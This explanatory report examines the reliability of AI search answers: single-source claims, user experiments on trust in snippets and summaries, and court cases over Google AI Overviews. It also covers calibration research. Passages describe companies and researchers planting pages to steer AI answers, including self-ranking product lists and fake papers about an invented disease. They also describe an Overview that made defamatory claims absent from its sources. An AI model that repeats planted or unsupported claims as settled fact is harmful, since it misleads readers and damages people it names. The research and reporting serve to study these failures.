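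Tests of election answers before the US midterms in November 2026 produced failure rates from 12% to 90%, largely because the tests counted different things. The highest rate comes from Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error.

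Chatbots did better on practical questions about how to vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, judged 29% of answers to general questions in English to be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, but ISD thought 12% of all the answers could seriously mislead a voter. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late.

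These voting errors mostly differ from Germain's hot-dog ranking. One official election website is enough to establish an election's date, so a high error rate on such questions suggests outdated or misread pages more than a shortage of independent ones.

### The missing count

When Oumi tested AI Overviews by asking what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. The Overview linked to three pages, which The Star describes as a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't give the opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. If the answer came from these pages, it apparently relied on one of two conflicting dates in a single article, though a reader would have seen three sources.

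These audits check whether at least one cited page supports each claim, but none reports how many pages do. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight links and an average of about 13 claims each. An answer with eight links and 13 claims would pass the audit whether each claim was supported by only one page or by all eight. In the worked example of Bayes' rule, the probability was 0.5 with one page and 0.8 with two independent ones. A support rate of 89% can't show whether a typical claim has one supporting page or two independent ones.

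Zhang, He and Yao's influence score is the nearest thing to a measure of what each page contributes. The full formula for a cited page is:

influence = 0.20 × min(number of references ÷ 3, 1)
+ 0.15 × (1 − position of the first reference)
+ 0.20 × share of the answer's paragraphs that refer to the page
+ 0.25 × similarity of vocabulary
+ 0.20 × overlap in two- and three-word phrases

Position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end, and earlier references score higher. The first three terms carry 55% of the weight and depend on how the answer refers to the page. The other two depend on how closely the two texts match. By this measure, encyclopedia pages shaped answers much more than news pages did, with average scores of 0.21 and 0.07, although Zhang and colleagues found that the tools often cited news.

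The score doesn't count independent sources, because it applies to a whole answer and can't detect copying. If an answer engine had cited Germain's post and an exact copy on another website side by side, both would have received nearly the same high score, suggesting two influential sources when there was one. A page that supplied the most important sentence in a long answer might score close to zero. Nobody has tested the chosen weights against what the models actually used.

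Comparing engines shows how much their choice of pages varies, but it doesn't fill the gap either. Grossman et al. (2026) used 11,500 searches to compare Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model. They measured overlap as the number of sources two lists share, divided by the number of different sources across both. Two lists of eight sources score 0.14 if they share two and 0.23 if they share three. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the average was below 0.2.

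Tannenbaum found even less overlap among ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. When two of them answered the same question, they cited no page in common 84.9% of the time. He works for a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers, and his 15 questions were all about software for that purpose, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. A single engine also changes its sources from day to day. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got another AI Overview, the two Overviews had exactly the same links only 0.24% of the time.

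Two engines that give the same answer while citing different pages may have corroborated each other, but different pages aren't necessarily independent sources, as the pages repeating Germain's hot-dog claim showed. Low overlap between the engines' citations suggests that each uses a small and changeable selection of the available pages. This matters little when a subject is well covered, because another selection would support the same answer, but on a poorly covered subject an answer might mention a dissenting page one day and omit it the next.

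A first count of sources per claim may be possible without collecting new data. Xu and colleagues told their checking model to list every cited page relevant to each claim, and they have released their data and code, but they don't report how long the lists were. Anyone counting the pages would have to separate those that support a claim from those that contradict it. They would also have to check that the model hadn't stopped after the first match, because the human reviewers judged its verdicts using only the pages it had listed. This would give the number of supporting pages, but finding how many are independent would require tracing where each page got the claim.

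## Do readers notice, and do they believe it?

Most readers see only an AI answer and a few links, and have to decide from those how far to believe it. Researchers have mostly tested how people respond to answers that are wrong or one-sided. This differs from testing single-source answers, which can be right, but the experiments still measure how readily people accept a direct answer.

### A wrong snippet on a balanced page

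In their 2022 experiment, Bink and colleagues asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether each of four medical treatments works. They asked, for example, whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does) and whether traction helps with lower back pain (it doesn't). The researchers chose questions that had left most people in a small pilot unsure. They took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which bring together the clinical evidence on a treatment.

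Each participant gave an answer, looked at a page of ten search results, rated the credibility of each result and then answered again. The researchers had classed five of the ten results as correct and five as incorrect, so the page as a whole favoured neither side. Only the format and content of the top result changed. Everyone saw all four versions, each with a different treatment:

| Top result | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
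|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 67 of 96 | 63 | 10 | 14 |
| Snippet with the right answer | 58 | 72 | 24 | 10 |
| Snippet with the wrong answer | 60 | 31 | 4 | 33 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant's first answer | 58 | 52 | 23 | 29 |

The last two columns follow from the published test statistics, which match these numbers exactly if the analysis counted each participant ten times, once for each search result. Counting this way makes the effects look more certain than they are. If each person counts once, the harm from the wrong snippet is still far too large to be chance. The benefit of the right snippet is less certain, and the other two changes could easily be chance.

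The numbers also roughly measure how well people told right snippets from wrong ones. Participants who started with a wrong answer saw a right snippet 76 times and adopted its answer 47 times (62%). Those who started with the right answer saw a wrong snippet 118 times and adopted its answer 62 times (53%). The first rate is only 1.2 times the second. In the *ClashEval* test of language models, the same ratio ranged from 1.3 for GPT-3.5, the worst model, to 2.9 for Claude Opus, the best. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because their questions were chosen to be hard and they couldn't open any of the pages. Still, by Goldman's standard they were close to non-discriminating reflectors of the snippets.

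Participants also became more confident in their answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence rose from about 3.5 to 4.89, whether the snippet was right or wrong. It rose to 4.41 even when there was no snippet, although the page contained equal evidence for both sides. The wrong snippets got higher credibility ratings than the right ones, 8.5 against 6.8 on an 11-point scale. The experiment used only one right and one wrong snippet for each treatment, so this difference may come from those particular texts.

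After seeing a wrong snippet, 80% of people who had been unsure at the start ended up with the wrong answer, compared with 44% of those who had been confident. Some of this difference is reasonable, because new evidence should sway people more when they have little reason to favour either answer. But people often search because they are unsure, so this group is also the most exposed to wrong snippets.

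The follow-up, *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), used questions with no right answer: whether obesity is a disease, whether students should have to wear uniforms and whether intellectual property rights should exist. Its 182 participants had mild or neutral views, and this time they could open the results. The researchers had checked the results for credibility and alternated them between the two sides. On a seven-point scale, participants who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points towards agreement, while those who saw one against moved 0.28 points towards disagreement.

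Some of them also adopted the snippet's reasoning. The researchers sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and practical. Of 99 participants who hadn't already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32 (32%) used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with the one in seven expected by chance, but that assumes people are equally likely to use every kind of argument, which they probably aren't. Since every page had a snippet in first place, the study also can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being at the top.

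Many of these participants explained what had persuaded them, and one objected that the snippet "did not seem like it came from a reputable source". Among those who held a mild view that the snippet opposed, only 14% adopted the snippet's view. But fewer than one in five participants opened any result, and about half of the clicks went to the snippet's own page.

### A summary that added no evidence

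A featured snippet draws the reader's attention to one page's evidence. But in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested a summary that contained nothing new. This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same 12 results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

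One group saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled as an AI Overview, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o had written each summary from the 12 results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

Compared with seeing no summary, reading a summary of benefits made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and reading a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average reader of the benefits summary ended up more favourable than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. These shifts are modest, but participants spent only a few minutes on the whole study.

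In the odds calculation, a summary of evidence already on the page should have a likelihood ratio of 1, like a copied web page. A reader could reply, as Coady might, that whoever wrote the summary had presumably weighed the two sides and found one stronger. If true, that would be a good reason for the reader to change their view, but in this experiment the researchers had told the model which side to take. The result therefore shows how much a one-sided summary can influence readers without adding evidence, though real AI Overviews may be less one-sided.

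Placing the summary at the top rather than in the middle had a smaller effect. It shifted attitudes by a further 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though the figure for benefits could be chance. Position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries of harms changed both intentions and policy support by about a third of a point, wherever they appeared. Any changes from summaries of benefits were too small to distinguish from zero.

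Summaries of benefits influenced people more when they knew little about the topic or had more trust in AI in general. Familiarity with the topic mattered less for summaries of harms. All participants read a page they hadn't searched for, with invented web addresses and links that didn't work, so the experiment can't show how many would have checked the summary if they could.

### Asking a model instead of searching

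In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), participants asked their own questions, whereas in those earlier experiments the researchers decided what was on the page. The study asked 90 Americans to imagine that they ran an urban delivery service and had to choose between two sport utility vehicles, five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that replied in prose.

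The tool cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. In the first four comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers had picked the fifth comparison because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The model gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. In that comparison, 93% of participants using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the tool.

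All 51 people using the tool chose the vehicle that its answers favoured. For 27 of them, that was the wrong one. The other 24 chose correctly because their wording, or a series of separate questions, had produced the right figures. None of them had caught and corrected a mistake. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues point out in the first version of *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) that the wrong figure was abnormally small for such a large vehicle, but nobody who received it asked again.

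Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, even though more than half of the people using the tool had received a wrong answer. The people using the tool enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search, though some complained that the tool gave no sources.

The study's main limit, as that complaint suggests, is that the spring 2023 tool didn't search the web, so its mistake came from the model and participants had no link to follow. Current answer engines are better in both respects. The experiment is still good evidence that people may accept a fluent answer without questioning it, particularly when nothing in it signals doubt. In a follow-up experiment, coloured highlights on the doubtful figures led more people to check.

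### What people do with their own searches

People might be more careful with questions that matter to them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, observed real searches by paying 1,065 American Chrome users to keep an extension in their browsers for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest were redirected to Google's AI Mode, but so many quit or found ways around it that their results are hard to interpret.

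Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites 0.38 times on average when they saw the Overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the Overview cut clicks by 38%. It also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. In a later summary for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revise the drop in clicks to 39.8% and the increase in the share of searches without a click to 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

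Over 95% of participants in both groups said they had noticed no change in their search page or weren't sure. So most of the people who lost their AI Overviews for two weeks apparently didn't miss them. They also didn't find searching less satisfying or information harder to find. A survey after two weeks could easily fail to detect a few seconds saved on each search, so Overviews may still be useful. But if people had been giving up a lot of convenience, more of them would probably have noticed.

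Only Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them, affected clicks. The mock-page experiment also found that position matters. But Google decides where each Overview goes and may put them lower for different kinds of questions, which could also explain the difference.

Few people open the links inside an Overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

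The 1% is approximate, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each Overview and collected the results pages again in April, so some people may have seen a different page. In the newer experiment, links inside Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that refers to searches with an Overview, it is about three clicks per hundred searches. With either figure, when a link is the only sign of where a claim came from, almost no one opens it. Desktop users could see up to three sources listed beside the Overview, but phone users might see none until they tapped to show more.

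A reader who doesn't click may not have been misled, or even have believed the answer. Someone who wanted a film's release date may have read it and left. Search companies call this good abandonment, and they find it hard to recognise. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure built for Microsoft that infers success from behaviour such as scrolling and rewording a query. On searches without a click, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Since even this measure often fails to tell satisfied readers from those who gave up, a count of missing clicks can't show how many people believed an answer.

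People weren't checking much before AI answers either. In the browser-extension experiment, 54% of the affected searches ended without a click even when the Overview was hidden. Across all Google searches in the United States, the share without a click may have been as high as 68% in early 2026, according to an analysis reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

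Searching further doesn't always help. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier study of people using ordinary search to check misleading news articles. Of 765 queries, 46% came from people who ended up believing the article. People who recognised that it was misleading made slightly more queries (1.8 on average, compared with 1.5) and got results from higher-rated sites. Those who believed it tended to reuse words from its headline, which can lead to a data void, where most pages repeat the same story. A fair comparison for an AI answer is therefore one or two quick searches, which also often leave people misinformed.

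### Trust, action and evidence

People can say they trust AI answers, act on them, or trust well-supported ones more than others. The evidence on each of these is different, though discussions of "trust in AI" often treat them as one thing.

Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information online. Trust was only moderate, averaging about 3.4 out of 5. Yet when the same people saw an AI Overview, they opened far fewer pages than they would have without it. A person can doubt AI in general and still see no reason to doubt a particular sentence in an AI answer.

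There is less evidence about what people do after reading an answer. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which over 80% of pregnant women said that online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, while only 42% said they checked it with their doctors. These figures are self-reported and cover all online information. The vehicle experiment observed choices directly, and every participant followed the tool, but they did not have to drive the vehicles they picked. In the mock-page study, participants said what they intended to do, such as whether they were likely to drink raw milk, but the researchers did not check what they drank later. None of this shows how often people act on a wrong AI answer when their own health or money is at stake.

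The most discouraging finding from the experiments is that participants' trust did not depend on the quality of the answers. They were equally confident after right and wrong snippets, and they rated a tool that had misled more than half of them as just as reliable as ordinary search. But these experiments compared right answers with wrong ones, and readers who can't tell those apart may still be able to tell strong evidence from weak when the evidence is visible.

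In a settled answer it isn't visible, so even an ideal reader would have trouble. Suppose that 80% of an engine's answers have strong support and are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% repeat a single page and are right half the time. If all of them sound equally sure, the best a reader can do is to trust each one at the average rate:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

This reader is perfectly calibrated across all the answers, but overconfident by 0.36 about each one that relies on a single source. More scepticism wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also lower trust in the answers that deserve it. To do better, the reader needs some sign of which answers rely on a single source.

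None of these studies varied the number of sources behind an answer. The snippets each came from one page, the mock results stayed the same whatever the summary claimed, and the vehicle tool had no sources. Agarwal and Sen hid real Overviews without changing what they were based on. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a large field experiment at *The Washington Post* that randomly assigned 37,561 readers to see either ordinary search results or the same kind of results under an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The experiment did not randomize how many articles the answer drew on.

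A direct test would show readers the same answer with different sources: one page, two independent pages, or one page and a copy of it. In the worked example, a reader's belief in the claim should then be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The experiments on the illusion of consensus suggest that many readers would give the copy too much weight, but their participants read the separate articles or posts. Someone reading an AI answer usually has only the links to judge the sources by.

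## What harm has followed?

To show that a single-source answer harmed someone, an investigator has to find the answer, trace its claim to one origin and identify a person harmed by it. Published cases usually don't identify such a person. In one of the most important cases, the answer also contained claims found in none of its sources, so it was a different kind of error.

### Health

The clearest health case was a test in which Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They linked it to computer screens and posted fake papers about it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, ChatGPT might then suggest bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. All the papers came from one team, so reading more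 than one would have given no extra reason to believe the disease was real.

An invented name creates its own data void. Nobody had written a page denying that bixonimania exists, because nobody had heard of it. But its absence from other sources was evidence that it wasn't real, since a medical reference work that covers sore eyelids would probably mention a real condition with these symptoms. An answer engine that looks only for pages containing the word would miss this evidence.

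The test showed what chatbots would tell someone with sore, itchy eyes, but not what anyone did after reading the answer, so the harm was only possible. These symptoms can come from an infection or an allergy, and someone who blamed a screen might put off treatment.

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that its investigation had found Google's AI Overviews giving bogus information about liver function tests, which could leave people with serious liver disease thinking they were healthy (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Google removed the Overviews for two searches asking for the normal range of these tests, but they still appeared when the newspaper tried slight variations, such as "lft reference range". The British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removal but worried that people who worded the question differently might still get a misleading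 answer.

Normal ranges differ between laboratories and can depend on a patient's age and sex. The Overview may have presented one laboratory's figures as the normal range, which would be a single-source error, or it may have made up figures that no laboratory uses. In either case, the reporting shows a risk to patients but doesn't show that any patient was injured.

Google has said AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. But the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that the warnings were missing when people first saw medical advice, and appeared below the answer in smaller, lighter type. Google didn't deny this. A reader who stopped at the first few lines would have seen the advice without the warning.

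### Reputation

A Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) barred Google from repeating claims about two related publishing companies. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the name of the companies' online shop. On 20 January 2026, accepting that suggestion produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It claimed that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid detection. It also advised readers to be extremely careful and not to pay unjustified demands.

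The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business. It didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that business. By the definitions used so far, the invented connection was a misreading, so this isn't an example of harm from a single-source answer. The judgment still matters because it addresses who is responsible for an AI answer's wording.

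The publishers' lawyer emailed Google a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business. The court found that the earlier answers had violated the companies' rights. It was deciding whether to stop the claims, not whether to award damages, so the judgment doesn't establish how many customers the publishers lost.

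Google argued it was only relaying other people's words. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm, because it helps people find pages that others wrote. Such a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google said the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. It also pointed to negative customer reviews and forum complaints about the publishers.

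The court rejected the comparison between the AI Overview and a list of links. The Overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, added advice and, most importantly, made claims that the linked pages didn't contain. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but Google could have compared its own answer with the sources. The court also thought that people need search results, but not AI Overviews, to use the internet. The reviews weren't proof of what the customers had written, and they contained nothing reliable about subscription traps or the supposed connection.

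The court's reasoning about whether readers should check an Overview applies to any answer presented as settled fact. It compared the Overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself. A publisher can be liable for such a headline even if the article would correct it. The Overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every answer. Google can't easily promote Overviews as a way to save time and also rely on readers to check them.

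The judgment would probably give less help to someone harmed by an answer that accurately repeats one false page. The court's strongest reason, that the linked pages didn't contain the claims, would no longer apply because the answer would match its source. The court also worried that the publishers had no one else to sue, since no website had made the connection. The victim of a false page can try to sue whoever wrote it. Google might still be liable, because the court also relied on the Overview's wording and structure.

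Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled the other way in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the court found that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers' content, and that an average user would recognise them as information gathered from other websites.

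*KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two rulings and argues that they don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin answers stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, while the Munich answer went beyond its sources. The legal questions also differed, since the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks in its own advertising, not whether a damaging claim was false. Still, the Berlin reasoning is the better precedent for an answer engine that has faithfully repeated one bad page.

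The courts also made different assumptions about readers. The Berlin court assumed that the average user knows the text comes from elsewhere, while the Munich court assumed that users have no reason to look further. Both can be true of the same person, since someone can know that an answer has sources without ever opening them. The browsing studies found that people rarely open an Overview's links, which supports the Munich court's expectation about behaviour.

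*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on liability and lists Munich alongside rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The list leaves out Berlin and combines different kinds of case. The Hamm ruling of May 2026 concerned a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot gave its two doctors specialist titles they didn't hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). A clinic knows its doctors' qualifications and can easily correct a chatbot that gets them wrong, whereas Google can't know whether every publisher in Germany is honest. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, so neither ruling settles the law.

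### Commerce

Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. A company would do this whether or not its product was the best, so the ranking is almost no evidence that it is. An answer engine that turned such a list into a plain recommendation would be presenting an advertisement as a finding. This would harm buyers who chose a worse product and rivals who lost the sale.

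Lily Ray, the search consultant who had told Germain that one article could change AI answers, measured how often this happens in 100 searches for business software. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a company's own list did not recommend that company, so the crudest form of self-promotion usually failed.

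The list could still have influenced those answers by supplying the names of other products. A company has little reason to give a competitor undeserved praise, which makes this less worrying, but it can choose which competitors to mention and may prefer those it expects to beat. The other 17% of answers aren't necessarily all errors, since some companies that rank themselves first may deserve a recommendation. Nobody can tell from these figures how many buyers made a worse choice.

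In May 2026 Google changed its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Ticong reports that Google called the new wording a clarification of rules it already enforced. The BBC had found similar tactics involving medical supplements and retirement finance, where bad advice could harm people much more than a poor choice of software.

By October, Ray had found a 38% drop in AI Overviews' citations of self-ranking lists. The policy may have contributed, but if it only clarified existing rules, the new wording alone can't explain much of the drop. Google also ran four spam updates in 2026, any of which could have reduced the citations. A comparison with lists from reviewers who had nothing to sell would help show whether Google had targeted self-promotion or begun citing fewer lists overall. Ray has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies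 that Google has penalised.

According to Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, a paper from Cornell Tech shows why manipulation is hard to stop at the source. Even a perfectly enforced spam policy would not prevent honest mistakes. The website that wrongly assured pregnant women that salmonella would not harm their babies, for example, wasn't trying to manipulate Google.

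### Why a wrong answer can cost more than a bad link

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and one of the ten pages in the search results makes a false claim. If a tenth of them open that page, 100 people read the claim. If an AI answer repeats it above the results, nearly all 1,000 may read it. Some won't believe it, but many more people could be misled.

These readers also become less useful to each other as a check. Someone who doubts an answer might ask a colleague, whose agreement would normally be evidence that the answer is right. If the colleague got her view from the same AI answer, her agreement adds no evidence. She may not mention where she got it, or even remember.

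Not everyone will see the same text, because Google generates its AI answers anew and, as LG Berlin II noted, nobody can be sure of reproducing one. This may spare some readers a particular error, but it makes the error harder to document and correct. The Munich publishers relied partly on emails with the Overviews attached to prove what Google had shown. If the error had been on a web page, they could have pointed to a fixed address and asked the page's owner to change the text. Google can remove an answer for everyone at once, which the owners of scattered web pages cannot do, but the liver-test searches show how a small change in wording can get around such a removal.

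An AI answer also makes competing pages less visible. In a list of search results, a bad page appears next to others that might contradict it, but someone who reads only the AI answer doesn't see them. Ray told the BBC that search was moving from ten links that people could compare towards a "one true answer" world. A post on the BMJ's blog site makes a similar point about health, with an estimate that AI summaries cut visits to websites by 40–60%, slightly more than the browser experiment found.

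The error can then become a source for later AI answers. Ray argues that mass-produced AI pages are often full of errors, which Google's AI answers can repeat as fact. In October 2026, Google told website owners that it was "critical" to check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it.

The website of the oil-storage company that alarmed ProPublica's reporters was built with AI. Elliott and his colleagues found a line in its code telling the owner to request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and traced the site to a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Google's AI Overview nevertheless seemed to confirm that the business was genuine. When Elliott searched for an award that the website claimed the company had won, the Overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients" and praised its rapid expansion. The Overview had apparently relied on the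 company's own website, but its answer sounded like an outside opinion.

The reporters found the problem before publishing, so this was a near miss. If they had printed the claim about 850 employees, ProPublica, a newsroom known for careful work, would have appeared to corroborate it. Answer engines could then have cited ProPublica instead of the website.

Copies like this can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose an answer engine repeats the claim from the single page in the worked example, and three websites publish the answer. The probability that the claim is true should stay at 0.5, but an engine that treated the three websites as independent would raise it to 0.98. No case here shows a false claim passing from an AI answer to a web page and then into another AI answer, so how often this happens is unknown.

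Human writers create the same problem without AI, as they did with the date of the Munich ruling. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dated it to Friday 12 June, as did ASIS International, an association for security professionals. But the judgment is dated 28 May, and The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) had already covered it on 9 June. An answer engine that retrieved only the first two pages would find the same wrong date in both.

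## Can more careful wording fix it?

An answer engine could match its wording to the evidence, writing "is" for a claim that is almost certain and "may be" for a doubtful one. This works only if the system estimates how likely the claim is to be true and readers take the wording to imply roughly that likelihood.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it states with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. The Brier score is a common way to grade stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0.

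Suppose a model is 98% sure that it has read its pages correctly, and the claims it repeats from them are true 60% of the time. If it states each claim with 98% confidence, its average score is:

0.6 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.98)² = 0.384

If it states each claim with 60% confidence, the score improves:

0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.240

A model that said 50% every time would score 0.25, so this one would do better by always saying 50% than by stating 98%. It may have read the page accurately, but it treated its confidence that the page makes a claim as confidence that the claim is true. An engine that had just read Germain's post could be almost certain that the post named him hot-dog-eating champion, but that certainty had no bearing on whether the post was true.

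Confusing the two kinds of confidence affects whether an answer engine keeps searching, as well as how it words its answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target when they build and test models, partly because models increasingly have to decide for themselves whether to act, gather evidence or check a result. An answer engine that has found one page on a subject and is already 98% confident has little reason to search again.

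### What retrieved pages do to confidence

Researchers can ask a model to give a percentage confidence with each answer. Much of the work on improving these percentages, including a 2025 method that used reinforcement learning (training by reward), has tested models that answer from memory. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on questions from four collections, with three retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question.

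Liu and colleagues' main measure was expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and found the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error averaged between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and search method. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got half of them right would have an error of 0.4. An earlier study they cite treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

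The researchers then controlled the passages to find out what was inflating the models' confidence. Two of the models answered questions using one passage containing the right answer, then again with two more passages added. Irrelevant extra passages made the models more confident. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same and calibration got much worse. A person who read one page and then found two that contradicted it would normally become less sure.

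In this experiment, the right answer was always somewhere in the text, so the results don't show how confident a model becomes when the only page it finds is wrong, as happened with the hot dogs.

Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for handling unhelpful text. A model should ignore irrelevant passages and fall back on its own knowledge when the passages contradict each other or when none of them helps. They tried putting the rules in the prompt and also tried training the models to follow them. For the training, they had each model generate many responses and kept about 2,000 that judged the passages correctly, applied the rules and stated a confidence close to the outcome, as measured by the Brier score. The table averages the results for the four models. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

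| Method | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer and a confidence | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning too | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Ask three times and average the confidence | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Put the rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Train on answers and confidence alone | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Train on reasoning that follows the rules | 0.30 | 0.73 |

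Putting the rules in the prompt reduced the calibration error but made the models' confidence a slightly worse guide to which answers were right, probably because it lowered their confidence in all their answers. Training them to reason about the passages improved both measures, but the calibration error was still 0.30, above the 0.25 mark. All four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and larger models may do better.

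The rules also do little about the single-source problem. In the training examples, either the right answer was among the passages or no passage answered the question. None of the examples had a wrong passage with nothing to contradict it, so a model could learn that an uncontradicted passage is right. The model's own knowledge wouldn't help much either when the question is about something that happened, or that someone made up, after its training ended.

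### Guessing without a page

The best-known current figures on AI overconfidence come from tests with no pages at all. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test. It covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and tells models to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 counts as wrong, while "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The firm calls the result the hallucination rate:

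wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

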